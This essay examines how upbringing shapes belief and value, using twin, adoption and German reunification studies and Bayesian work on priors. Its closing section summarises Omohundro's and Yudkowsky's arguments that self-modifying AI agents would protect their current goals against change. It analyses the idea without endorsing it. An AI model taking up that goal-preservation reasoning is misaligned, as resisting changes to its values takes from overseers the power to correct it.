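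Critics doubt that twin studies can support such precise conclusions. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, a reply to Alford's team, objects to the method's assumptions and notes that molecular genetics has largely replaced it. The most disputed assumption is that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are. Identical twins may spend more time together, and other people may treat them more alike. If this makes their politics more similar, the formula will count the effect as genetic. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations of this kind with new data and found little support for them. But their team included Alford, Funk, Hibbing and Hatemi, who were defending their own method.

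Another problem biases the estimates in the opposite direction. People often marry someone who shares their outlook. In a twin-family study reported by PsyPost, a psychology news site, parents who favoured social conformity tended to have partners who favoured it too. The fraternal twins of such couples share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes them more alike than the method assumes. The formula then counts some of the effect of their genes as an effect of their surroundings. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. The change with age is easier to believe, because errors that stayed the same size would affect the estimates for teenagers and adults equally.

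Adopted children provide a more direct test, since they share a home with their parents but not genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* is a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Both parents still influenced most of the seven attitudes it measured, partly through genes and partly through the home they provided. The influence of genes was strongest for religiousness and social liberalism, while that of the home was strongest for political orientation and egalitarianism, the conviction Cohen suspected he owed to his childhood.

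The adoption study's result is hard to reconcile with several large twin-family studies that found little influence from parents. Those studies could only infer the effect of the home from the resemblance that genes didn't explain. An adopted child's resemblance to her adoptive parents shows that effect directly, as long as agencies don't place children with families similar to their birth families. The adoption study used a single, fairly small sample, but it is better evidence on this point. The influence of the home probably weakens in adulthood without disappearing.

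Most twin research measures *how* religious people are, not which religion they belong to, so even a perfect study of this kind wouldn't settle what Cohen's sisters would have believed. Thomas Bouchard, one of Koenig's co-authors, studied real twins who had grown up apart and, Discover reports, attributed about half of the variation in religiosity to genes. Two separated sisters might well be equally devout, then, but their shared genes could hardly explain why one was a Presbyterian and the other a Catholic.

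Estimates like these also describe only the differences within a particular population. Suppose every family in a town is Catholic. In a twin study there, the religion of the home would explain none of the differences between people, because the homes don't differ. Yet nearly everyone there might have been Hindu if they had grown up in a Hindu town. So the low figure of 18 per cent for shared surroundings in Koenig's study doesn't count against Hick's comparison between the American South and Saudi Arabia. To test that comparison, researchers need to study people from different societies.

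### East and West Germans

Societies are hard to compare because they usually differed before anyone studied them. Germany after 1945 comes closer to an experiment. The positions of the occupying armies and bargaining between the Allies decided where the border ran, and average incomes in the two halves had been almost identical before the war. From 1949 until it joined the West in 1990, the East was a communist state with low inequality and heavy state control.

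*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) examines how communism affected people's political preferences, using a large household survey. In 1997 and 2002, the survey asked who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people needing care. In 1997, people who had lived in East Germany before reunification were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state", depending on the group in need. These estimates adjust for differences in income, age, education and work.

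The gap was larger for people who had lived longer under communism. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were children or young adolescents when communism ended, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. About a quarter of the overall gap seems to have come from financial self-interest rather than conviction, because the poorer eastern states were receiving large transfers from the rest of the country.

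Migration could explain some of the gap in preferences between East and West Germans, because people who disliked state control may have left the East. About three million people moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if these departures explained the whole gap, each person who stayed would have kept the same preferences after reunification. But the gap also narrowed among people who answered the survey in both years, and this accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall narrowing.

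At that rate, the gap would have closed between 20 and 40 years after reunification, but the narrowing slowed. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017, which brought the sample to about 24,800 people. The gap in opinions about the unemployed was still on course to close by 2025. At the pace since 2002, however, the gap would take another 98 years to close for opinions about the sick and another 208 for opinions about people needing care. The last two figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they come from changes too small to be statistically significant, but they mean that the gap had almost stopped closing on most of the questions.

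Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap between East and West Germans did not narrow significantly after 2002. Most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones. West Germans had meanwhile become more favourable to the state. People can also reject a regime and keep an attitude that it encouraged. Even East Germans who had opposed the communist regime and joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 started out more favourable to state provision than West Germans in four of the five areas.

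Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also examined about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one parent from the East favoured the state more in all five areas, although the difference was statistically significant only for families and the old. Being born in the East made no significant difference once the economists accounted for the parents. Genes are an unlikely explanation, since the border didn't sort Germans by their genes. The parents probably passed on what they had learned under the East German system.

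Other research is less consistent. Stefan Svallfors, who used a different international survey, found that East German attitudes to state intervention converged quickly with West German ones, and that young people in East and West no longer differed. But laboratory experiments with students showed no convergence in attitudes to solidarity and fairness. Some economists also argue that the two halves of Germany already differed before 1945. And because the first answers date from 1997, they may partly reflect the privatizations and rising unemployment that followed reunification. Growing up in the East probably had a lasting effect, but its size is uncertain.

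### Migrants and graduate students

Migrants also change societies, and some attitudes from the old one seem to persist. Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that the views of immigrants' children about redistribution correlate with the culture of the country their family came from. But it is harder to tell from migrants than from East Germans how much a society shapes people's views, because most migrants chose to move. Someone who dislikes depending on the state may go to a country where people feel the same way, and will then seem to have acquired that attitude there.

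In *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, Griaznova (2025) found signs of this in the same German survey. She followed 8,567 people from 1997 to 2002, including immigrants from Poland, Turkey, Russia and Kazakhstan. The Poles, most of whom had come to work, soon held views like those of West Germans, partly, she thinks, because of the kind of person who chooses to migrate. The immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan were mainly ethnic Germans with a legal right to resettle, so she considers them a fairer test. They adapted more slowly, and their views on some policies remained different from those of West Germans. But there were only 147 observations for Russia and 140 for Kazakhstan, so a few unusual people could have affected the result.

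She also questions the usual reading of the East German studies. Economists treat West Germans as a fixed standard that East Germans gradually approached, but the two groups may have influenced each other. She prefers to study migrants because, as smaller groups, they have little influence on the culture they join.

Self-selection would also complicate any study of philosophers. Cohen's evidence that Oxford and Harvard produced opposite views about the analytic/synthetic distinction was his own impression of the philosophers of his generation. An exact count would have been better, but it wouldn't have shown whether the universities changed students' views or attracted students who already held them. A student who already admires Quine has a reason to apply to Harvard, and Harvard may have a reason to prefer him. A good study would record students' opinions before they arrived and then compare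 students who ended up at different universities for reasons unconnected with philosophy. Cohen was such a student, since he chose Oxford on a whim, but his case alone can't show what he would have believed if he had gone to Harvard.

We can't safely infer an answer from the German results either. The East Germans surveyed had spent about thirty years under communism on average, while a doctorate takes only a few years. But new graduate students may never have thought about the distinction, in which case their teachers have no earlier belief to overcome.

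### How often belief would differ

A little arithmetic puts the surveys of families and of Germans on the same scale. Of every 100 Americans raised Catholic, 62 are Catholic as adults. Of every 100 raised Protestant, 79 are still Protestant, so at most 21 can be Catholic. If upbringing is the only reason for this difference, at most 21 of the first 100 would now be Catholic had they grown up in Protestant homes. So at least 41 of the 62 Catholics, or 66 per cent, would have believed something else.

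The table shows the same calculation for other groups. The first four rows use the figures from Pew Research Center, and the last two use the 2017 answers reported by Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln.

| People who hold the view | Imagined change | Hold it now, per 100 | Would hold it, per 100 | Would have believed otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican teenagers | Democratic parents | 81 | at most 11 | at least 86% |
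| Catholic teenagers | Protestant parents | 81 | at most 18 | at least 78% |
| Catholic adults | Protestant upbringing | 62 | at most 21 | at least 66% |
| Protestant adults | Catholic upbringing | 79 | at most 38 | at least 52% |
| East Germans who want the state to support families | life in the West | 48 | 35 | at least 27% |
| East Germans who want the state to support the unemployed | life in the West | 74 | 69 | at least 7% |

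These minimums are too high if genes or anything else besides upbringing contributes to the differences. If upbringing explains the differences entirely, the true percentages could be well above the minimums. Many people who leave Protestantism presumably give up religion instead of becoming Catholic, so far fewer than 21 in 100 may convert. In the German rows, some people may have moved towards the state and others away from it, and those changes would cancel out in the averages. The last two rows also describe people who had by then shared a country with West Germans for 27 years.

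Cohen thought it overwhelmingly likely that each twin would have had her sister's religion. The figures for adults are compatible with most people having a different religious identity if they had been raised differently, but they don't show that it would be the one they were raised in. More than a third of people raised Catholic in America don't stay Catholic. Cohen's claim is more likely to hold for teenagers and for countries where hardly anyone leaves the local religion.

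Particular political attitudes seem to depend less on upbringing than religious and party labels do. About seven in ten West Germans, who had never lived under communism, wanted the state to support the unemployed, so most East Germans who agreed might have held that view even without living under communism. People have less reason to attribute an attitude to where they grew up if it is common everywhere.

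Upbringing matters least for facts that are easy to check. Catholic and Protestant parents teach their children the same capital of Maine, and a child who learns the wrong one will probably find out. Upbringing may matter more for factual beliefs that are harder to check. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine how people's lives turn out, which was a basic tenet of communism. Decades of teaching may explain this, but so may the different conditions in which the two groups lived. The statement in the survey was about the possibilities "in my life", and unemployment in the East was about twice as high as in the West. An East German who agreed with the statement and a West German who didn't may both have been right about their own lives.

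The preferences raise the same difficulty. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledge that some parts of the East German welfare system may have been better, but reply that West Germans would then want them too, unless they lacked the relevant information. Many West Germans may well have lacked it. A woman who had been ill under both systems would have known something about state provision that most West Germans didn't, and would have had a reason to prefer it. Her neighbour might have preferred it only because he was used to it. Cohen's third premise is about people like the neighbour, but both would have given the same answer in the survey.

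## Whether a prior can be judged by where it came from

A survey can't distinguish between what people's upbringing taught them about the world and the priors it gave them, meaning the probabilities they started with. Bayesians, who think that rational people update by Bayes' rule, treat the two very differently. They agree about how Ada and Bea, the twins raised in different adoptive families, should respond to a new report, but disagree about whether either twin could have started with the wrong priors.

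### Any coherent prior, or only one

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes subjective Bayesians as thinking that priors only have to be coherent. Coherent probabilities obey the rules of probability, so someone who is 90 per cent confident of a claim must be 10 per cent confident of its denial. Suppose that Ada starts out 90 per cent confident that God exists and Bea starts out 10 per cent confident. Both are coherent, so a subjective Bayesian would object to neither.

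Objective Bayesians require more of a prior than coherence. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought elementary consistency requires two people with the same relevant information to have the same prior. He criticized subjective Bayesians for allowing many different priors for the same state of knowledge. On his view, if the twins began with the same information but different priors, at least one of them had the wrong prior. His position applies uniqueness to the beginning of inquiry, while the subjective view is a very generous form of permissivism.

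Jaynes's demand is useful only if there is a way to find the right prior. This is easy for a die if all we know is that it has six faces, since each face should get a probability of one sixth. It is much harder for the existence of God. If the possibilities are that God exists and that God doesn't, it seems each should get a half. But if they are that there is no god, one god or several, it seems each should get a third, which makes the probability of at least one god two thirds. Ada and Bea could both try to start from ignorance and still divide up the possibilities differently, each in the way she learned at home.

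Neither view judges a prior by its origin. A subjective Bayesian would accept Ada's 90 per cent even if it had come to her in a dream. Jaynes would reject it unless it matched her information, however wise her parents were. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* defends a forward-looking approach it calls convergentist Bayesianism. This approach includes a basic norm that a person's opinions should converge to the truth as evidence comes in. The paper argues that Bayesians need this norm to justify Ockham's razor in statistics and machine learning. An inherited prior would then be less worrying if evidence could correct it, though the amount of evidence needed depends on the prior.

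### When evidence removes the difference

Ada's starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of God's existence and Bea's are 9 to 1 against it. If the twins agree on how strongly some evidence favours it, Bayes' rule gives these results.

| Strength of the evidence for the claim | Ada's confidence | Bea's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 90% | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 30 to 1 | 99.6% | 77% |
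| 1,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 99.1% |

If the evidence favours the claim by 1,000 to 1, it hardly matters which family raised them. If it favours the claim by only 3 to 1, Ada is nearly certain and Bea still thinks the claim is probably false. Seven independent pieces of evidence at 3 to 1 would together amount to more than 2,000 to 1, so enough weak evidence can have the same effect as strong evidence. But evidence about religion is often not independent. Seven neighbours who say that God answered their prayers may all have heard the same sermon about answered prayers the week before.

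The table also assumes that the twins agree about which way the evidence points. If they don't, the same evidence can drive them further apart. Suppose Ada is 90 per cent confident that a certain preacher is a true prophet, Bea is 10 per cent confident, and then a council of scholars condemns him. Ada's family taught her that scholars persecute true prophets, so she thinks the condemnation is twice as likely if he is genuine as if he is not. Bea thinks it is half as likely. Ada's confidence rises to 95 per cent and Bea's falls to 5. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove that shared evidence drives two Bayesians apart exactly when the more confident one thinks it favours the claim and the less confident one thinks it counts against it.

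Learning one uncontroversial fact can turn agreement into a large disagreement, as Nielsen and Stewart show using an example with the same structure as this one. A fair coin "matches" the facts about God if it lands heads and God exists, or if it lands tails and God doesn't. Before the toss, both twins think a match is 50 per cent likely. Once they see the coin land heads, Ada is 90 per cent confident of a match and Bea is 10 per cent confident.

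In 1979 psychologists reported that people who read the same conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime became more convinced of whatever they had believed before. One of the psychologists, Lee Ross, later claimed with a colleague that no imaginable rule for using evidence could justify this response. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that claim, because Bayes' rule justifies the response for people with suitable priors. The people in the experiment may still have reasoned badly, for example by looking harder for faults in the studies they disliked.

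### Opinions that merge

Subjective Bayesians have often answered the charge that they allow people to start anywhere by pointing out that evidence will bring them together. The best-known theorem to this effect is by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who published it in 1962. Call the twins' probabilities P and Q, and measure the distance between them by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any single claim. The theorem has these conditions:

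- The twins see the same evidence, and it keeps accumulating.
- In the long run, the evidence would settle every question they have opinions about.
- Ada gives zero probability to everything to which Bea gives zero probability. In symbols, if Q(A) = 0 then P(A) = 0. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity.

If these conditions hold, Ada must give probability 1 to the prediction that the distance between her opinions and Bea's will shrink towards zero. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, Bea must do the same.

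QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this kind of merging with a simulated coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. At first, a sceptic gives heads a probability of 11 per cent and an optimist gives it 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. They still disagree about finer questions, such as exactly how biased the coin is, and the overall distance between their opinions has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

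Moral and religious disputes may not meet the conditions. Anyone can watch a coin, but Bea can only hear about Ada's religious experiences. Also, probably no series of observations would settle whether God exists, let alone whether liberty matters more than equality. The twins could come to agree about everything they will ever observe and still disagree as much as before on those questions.

Absolute continuity can fail too. If Bea's parents taught her that God's existence is impossible, and she gives it zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Nielsen and Stewart point out that nobody can follow a rule against giving zero probability to anything possible when there is a continuous range of possibilities, such as the exact length of a boxing match. They argue that absolute continuity isn't a requirement of rationality and that it assumes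 much agreement from the start. They prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a Bayesian must be certain only that she and the other person will either reach consensus or polarize.

The theorem also concerns what the twins should expect, which may differ from what will happen. QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist both gave zero probability to every exact long-run frequency of heads, including the coin's 65 per cent. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore doesn't cover that coin, and explaining why their opinions merged requires another theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Gordon Belot objects that such guarantees require people to be arrogant, because everyone must be fully confident of succeeding at something that people are typically not that good at.

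The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so the twins may not come close to agreeing within their lifetimes, which is all the time they have to decide what to believe.

### Disagreement between people who share a prior

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their probabilities for some claim after seeing their evidence are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence differs. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

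To see why, suppose that the twins share a prior, and that it is common knowledge that Ada is now 90 per cent confident and Bea 10. Ada's private evidence could be any of several things, but each possibility compatible with the common knowledge must leave her at 90 per cent, or her confidence wouldn't be common knowledge. Someone with the twins' prior who knew only what is common knowledge between them would average over these possibilities, and so would also be 90 per cent confident. But the same reasoning about Bea's evidence implies that this person would be 10 per cent confident, which is a contradiction. If the twins have different priors, there is no contradiction, because the 90 per cent belongs to someone with Ada's prior and the 10 per cent to someone with Bea's.

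The opinion the twins end up sharing need not lie between their two earlier ones. Suppose their shared prior is 50 per cent, and independent pieces of private evidence take Ada to 90 per cent and Bea to 80. Once they have told each other their opinions, both should be 97 per cent confident.

According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), Aumann's proof relies on assumptions he doesn't state in the theorem, including common knowledge that the prior is shared and that both people update on it in the standard way. Twins raised apart would struggle to know this about each other, even if it were true.

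In a blog post called *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a more familiar kind of disagreement that a common prior rules out. Suppose Ada expects the estimate Bea gives of some number next week to be too low, and tells her so. If they share a prior and both reason perfectly, Bea will take the warning into account, and Ada can't go on expecting the estimate to be too low. Real people often do. Either they are irrational or they have different priors, and anyone defending their rationality will naturally say they have different priors. Hanson asks whether that defence works when people think about how they got those priors.

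### Hanson's condition

Hanson (2006) points out in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that the usual Bayesian models treat everyone's prior as fixed and known to everyone. These models therefore can't represent Ada's beliefs about how likely she was to get a different prior, or about whether the process that gave her this one had anything to do with the truth.

Hanson gets round this by imagining a stage before the twins have priors. At that stage, Ada has a *pre-prior*, which gives probabilities both to facts about the world and to the various ways in which she and Bea might receive their priors. He then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality:

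q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q is Ada's pre-prior, E is any claim, p₁ is the prior Ada receives, and p₂ is the prior Bea receives. If Ada updated her pre-prior on who received which prior, she should arrive at the prior she received. This must hold for every assignment of priors that her pre-prior treats as possible, including those that never happened. This condition resembles the Reflection principle, but it compares Ada's opinions with those of an imagined earlier self instead of a later one.

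Hanson explains the idea behind the condition in his blog post by imagining you learn that, a few minutes ago, someone put a probe into your brain and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to change it back. Some ways of acquiring a prior are therefore worse than others, and a rational person's opinions about how she got her prior should be consistent with keeping it.

Now suppose that the adoption agency tossed a fair coin. Heads meant that Ada would go to the religious family, which would give her a prior of 0.9 for God's existence, and that Bea would go to the other family, which would give her 0.1. Tails meant the reverse. The coin landed heads. Pre-rationality requires two things of Ada's pre-prior:

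q(God exists | heads) = 0.9

q(God exists | tails) = 0.1

If the toss had nothing to do with God, learning its result shouldn't change the probability that God exists, so the probabilities given heads and given tails must both equal q(God exists). They can't if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so Ada can't satisfy the condition while believing both that the coin was unrelated to God's existence and that it determined which of the two priors she got.

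She could satisfy the condition by believing that the coin *was* related to the claim. But given the numbers, she would then have to think the coin had a 90 per cent chance of landing heads if God exists and only a 10 per cent chance if God doesn't. Bea received the opposite prior, so she would have to think the coin had a 10 per cent chance of landing heads if God exists. Each twin would have to believe that the toss tended to give *her* the accurate prior. This is the "origin dispute" of Hanson's title. If the twins agree that it was an ordinary coin, the condition requires them to assign the same prior probability to God's existence.

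If a believer in providence accepts that God guided the coin, she must also accept that God guided Bea into unbelief with the same toss. She would also be relying on a doctrine about God to defend her starting point for judging whether God exists.

In one of Hanson's own, less artificial examples, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they attribute this to their different priors. Neither can consistently think that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whether the universe is finite or infinite. Hanson also considers a gene for optimism. Siblings inherit such genes at random, so whether someone gets the optimistic version doesn't depend on whether optimism is appropriate. He thinks the same problem arises if children get their priors by copying the adults around them, because theories of how culture spreads give little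 reason to think that some children are better at copying the accurate adults. Some children may learn more from those adults, but Bayesians count that extra information as evidence, not as part of the prior.

An upbringing may still be more reliable than chance, but it can justify much less confidence than it produces. Suppose Ada would have been 50 per cent confident of a claim before she knew where she would grow up, and she thinks a family accepts 60 per cent of true claims of this kind and 40 per cent of false ones. Learning that her family accepts the claim would justify 60 per cent confidence. Learning that Bea's family, which is equally reliable and formed its view independently, rejects the claim should return her confidence to 50 per cent.

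Ada could keep her 90 per cent only by treating the two families very differently. Hanson's condition implies that once she knows her own prior, she can learn nothing more about the world from Bea's. In his blog post he describes this as believing that "my prior had special origins", and he thinks few people would believe it if they considered where priors come from.

### Whether anyone has a pre-prior

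*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Hanson's argument seriously but objects that no actual agent has ever held a pre-prior. Ada already knows which prior she received, so she gives no probability to having received another. It is unclear why she should care about a rule for beliefs she never had.

Hanson would answer that pre-priors represent what a person thinks about situations that might have occurred. Ada can suppose that the coin had landed tails without remembering a time before she was adopted. But she will naturally use her present opinions to do so. She is 90 per cent confident that God exists, and a coin toss wouldn't have changed whether God exists, so she is 90 per cent confident that God would have existed if it had landed tails. Her present opinions then satisfy Hanson's condition for heads and violate it only for tails. She can say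 that the unbeliever she would have become is the one who is mistaken.

Suppose Ada was almost adopted by a sect that thinks the moon is hollow. She knows that she would have grown up confident that it is, but that her upbringing would have had no effect on the moon. She violates Hanson's condition, yet she clearly has no reason to revise her opinion of the moon. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a related objection, which the programmer Wei Dai raised in two LessWrong posts about Hanson's paper. He argued that Hanson's condition implies that a rational process created you, which isn't always plausible.

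The post defends Hanson by reading him differently. On its reading, a person first learns how her beliefs arose and corrects for whatever was arbitrary. The condition then applies to what is left. Hanson's paper does allow for such background knowledge, which he calls B:

q(E | p₁, p₂, B) = p₁(E | B)

In the optimism gene example, B would include how siblings inherit genes. Someone who learned this would adjust her optimism towards the average for the species and could then treat her remaining tendencies as reasonable. The post's objection is that Hanson doesn't explain how learning B should produce this adjustment.

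A pre-prior might also be inherited, and Hanson doesn't assume that everyone has the same one. Suppose that Ada's upbringing gave her a pre-prior of 0.8 for God's existence and Bea's gave her one of 0.3. If each twin replaced her prior with her pre-prior, they would still be 50 percentage points apart because of how they grew up, and they would need further opinions about where their pre-priors came from. A commenter on the post contrasts Hanson's view with Yudkowsky's view that justification has to stop somewhere and that a biased origin isn't enough reason to give up a prior.

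The regress is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a pre-prior will supply the correct number, but less of a problem for Hanson's criticism of the twins. To see that the coin gave Ada no information about God, the twins only need to agree that theological facts don't affect how coins land. They have plenty of evidence about coins, and both families would have taught them the same thing about them.

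### What to do with a prior that fails

*Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, another LessWrong post, interprets Hanson as arguing that people who learn that an irrational process created their beliefs should come to agree with the people they might have been. Its example of such a process is a religious upbringing. For Ada and Bea, the obvious compromise is 50 per cent, but we would still need a reason to think that this is an improvement.

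A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* doubted that averaging priors would help. He imagined that everyone gets their priors by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten. The average prior for any claim is then 0.35, which seems to have no more to do with the truth than any single roll. Another commenter replied that averaging still reduces the expected error, if we measure error as the squared distance from the truth.

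Whether or not God exists, one twin has an error of 0.01 and the other 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If both moved to 50 per cent, each would have an error of 0.25. Someone who had no opinion about God and wanted the twins to be as accurate as possible on average would therefore advise them to compromise.

But Ada does have an opinion about God. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her error is 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.81, so her expected error is 0.09. Compromising would raise it to 0.25. Bea's calculation gives the same result for her. Each twin therefore expects the compromise to make her less accurate, even though it is certain to make the two of them more accurate on average.

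Wei Dai's example of a robot raises the same difficulty. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will give a later coin toss a 60 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. The robot can learn this and keep its belief without breaking any law of probability. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is still wrong with the robot's position, and with Wei Dai that Hanson doesn't explain how the robot should get out of it.

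Hanson replied in the comments that he was only proposing one more constraint on rational belief, and that it is too much to ask for a procedure that makes anyone fully rational from any starting point. The post's author answered that Wei Dai was asking about one particular robot, which is otherwise perfectly rational. The author compared Hanson's paper to John Nash's account of equilibrium in games, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It would have been unfair to demand that Nash also explain how players reach an equilibrium, but game theorists later found that reaching one is often difficult, which is some reason to think that his assumptions are too demanding. If nobody can explain how to become pre-rational, that will also count against Hanson's condition.

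The post suggests that one way to make progress is to consider a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can program it to repair a belief when it finds evidence that a ray has changed that belief. The robot then corrects itself by ordinary updating, because it already believes that cosmic rays are a bad source of beliefs.

Ada may be like this robot. If she already thinks that nobody should trust a prior that depended on a coin toss, learning about the agency's coin gives her a reason, by her own standards, to revise hers, and she doesn't need a pre-prior to see it. Schechter made a similar point in reply to Elga. Ada can check whether she holds this view about coin tosses by asking what she would advise a stranger in her position to do. But the cosmic-ray robot can repair itself only if enough of it is undamaged. Ada's upbringing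 may have affected the beliefs she would use for the repair, and if it taught her to make an exception for her own religion, she will find nothing to fix.

### Probabilities and preferences

Wei Dai thought that if Hanson's argument works for beliefs, it should also work for values, and people should then give up any preferences they owe to chance. Hanson disagreed. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* reports the same intuition as Hanson's. If two people find that only genetic chance made them differ, it seems reasonable for them to average their beliefs but not their values. If a coin toss led Ada to love music and Bea to love climbing, neither has reason to suspect she loves the wrong thing.

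Beliefs and values are hard to separate, however. When Bayesians explain a choice, they multiply the probability of each outcome by how much the person cares about it. A woman who never works on the sabbath may think there is a 10 per cent chance that God would punish her for working and dread the punishment a great deal, or she may think there is a 50 per cent chance and dread it a fifth as much. She would make the same choices either way. Hanson acknowledges in his blog post that we can trade probabilities against preferences like this without changing anyone's decisions, but he replies that we still mean different things when we call an outcome unlikely and when we say that it doesn't matter much to us. But if the woman's parents taught her to keep the sabbath before she could distinguish the two, she may not know whether they gave her a belief that Hanson's condition could challenge or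 a fear that it couldn't.

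## Whether surviving self-modification justifies a value

A woman who keeps the sabbath because her parents taught her to might point out that she could have stopped. She has lived for years among people who work on Saturdays, and she would rather stay as she is. This seems to give the value some justification that it didn't have when she was six. Whether it does is hard to tell from real people, because nobody can simply decide to care about something else, and people often don't notice their values changing. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied a simpler case, an agent that can rewrite its own values at any time.

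### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The Arbital entry *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can alter its own code or build a successor, it will only build successors that think the same way in that respect. Reflective consistency is weaker and requires only that the agent approve of building another agent like itself. For example, a "satisficer", which accepts any plan that is good enough, is reflectively consistent because it would approve of building another satisficer. But it isn't reflectively stable, because it might also build an agent that always looks for the best plan, since the results would be good enough too. An easygoing father may likewise be content with either an easygoing son or a driven one.

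The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument that most intelligent machines would keep their goals. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He summarized the case in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A machine that can change its own software has a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm will improve everything it does afterwards. But even a slight change to its goals would, by its present standards, spoil everything it does afterwards, so it will try to work out exactly what its goals are and protect them. For example, if a malicious stranger gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would then work against its original goal.

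Omohundro also expected such machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off by her own standards. A machine that noticed this pattern in itself would try to fix it, and would end up with preferences that fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. But making preferences consistent doesn't settle what they should be, because the traveller can break her circle by ranking any of the three cities first.

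### The murder pill

The standard illustration is about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. In LessWrong's *Preference stability* version, someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad.

To refuse the pill, Gandhi only needs to predict what each choice would lead to and judge the results by the values he has now. He doesn't need any special attachment to his own character. The values he would have after taking the pill matter to the decision only because they would affect what he did, so it makes no difference that he would then be glad he took it.

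A man who wanted only to kill people would refuse a pill that made him gentle. His reasoning would have the same form, since he would predict fewer murders and count that as a loss. LessWrong gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It would not remove that goal from itself, because fewer paperclips would then be produced.

### Apples and pears

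A small numerical example shows why passing this test can't establish which values are right. An agent can spend the next year pursuing either apples or pears, with these results.

| What the agent pursues | Apples it expects | Pears it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 2 |
| Pears | 2 | 10 |

Suppose an apple-lover cares only about how many apples there are. It expects 10 apples if it keeps its goal and 2 if it turns itself into a pear-lover, so it keeps its goal. A pear-lover expects 10 pears if it keeps its goal and 2 if it switches, so it also keeps its goal. Both were free to change, understood the consequences and chose not to. If there were a fact about which fruit is worth pursuing, at least one of them would be wrong about it, and the survival of their goals would not show which.

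An agent that foresees the consequences of changing its values will nearly always keep them, whether or not they are correct. Since it is about as likely to keep correct values as incorrect ones, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of its values being correct stay about the same after we learn that it kept them. Cohen's separated twins are in much the same position if each cares above all about serving God as her own church teaches, because each would then refuse a pill that gave her the other's religion.

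Yudkowsky (2016) names this phenomenon in the title of *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. A self-modifying machine has such a degree of freedom when it could have either of two properties and would want to keep whichever it had. He contrasts this with ordinary defects, such as playing poker badly or being unable to follow general relativity, which a machine will probably correct as it improves itself because almost any goal gives it a reason to. A machine that wants paperclips when it should want people to flourish has no such reason to change its goal, so learning more will only make it better at making paperclips.

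Yudkowsky adds that the same is true of Bayesian priors. A Bayesian who builds a copy of herself will want the copy to have her prior, or an updated version of it. Ada, who thought that meeting her twin sister halfway would make her less accurate, would want this too, even though she has her prior because of her adoption. Hanson's condition concerns whether she got the prior in a good way, and her wish to pass it on doesn't show whether she did.

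### When an agent would change its values

An agent that judges everything by its present values can still have a reason to give them up. The simplest is a bribe. Suppose someone promises the apple-lover 15 apples if it becomes a pear-lover. It expects 17 apples if it switches and 10 if it doesn't, so it switches, even though it won't care about the apples when they arrive. Any bribe of more than eight apples would be enough.

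Omohundro mentions three other exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal about its own goals, such as having its stored utility function equal zero for as long as possible. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save space if it didn't expect to need that part. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge to deter others who could see that desire from harming it. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman. Families that teach their sons never to let an insult pass are a human parallel. A son who learned this may be safer for it, but his safety is no evidence that insults deserve revenge.

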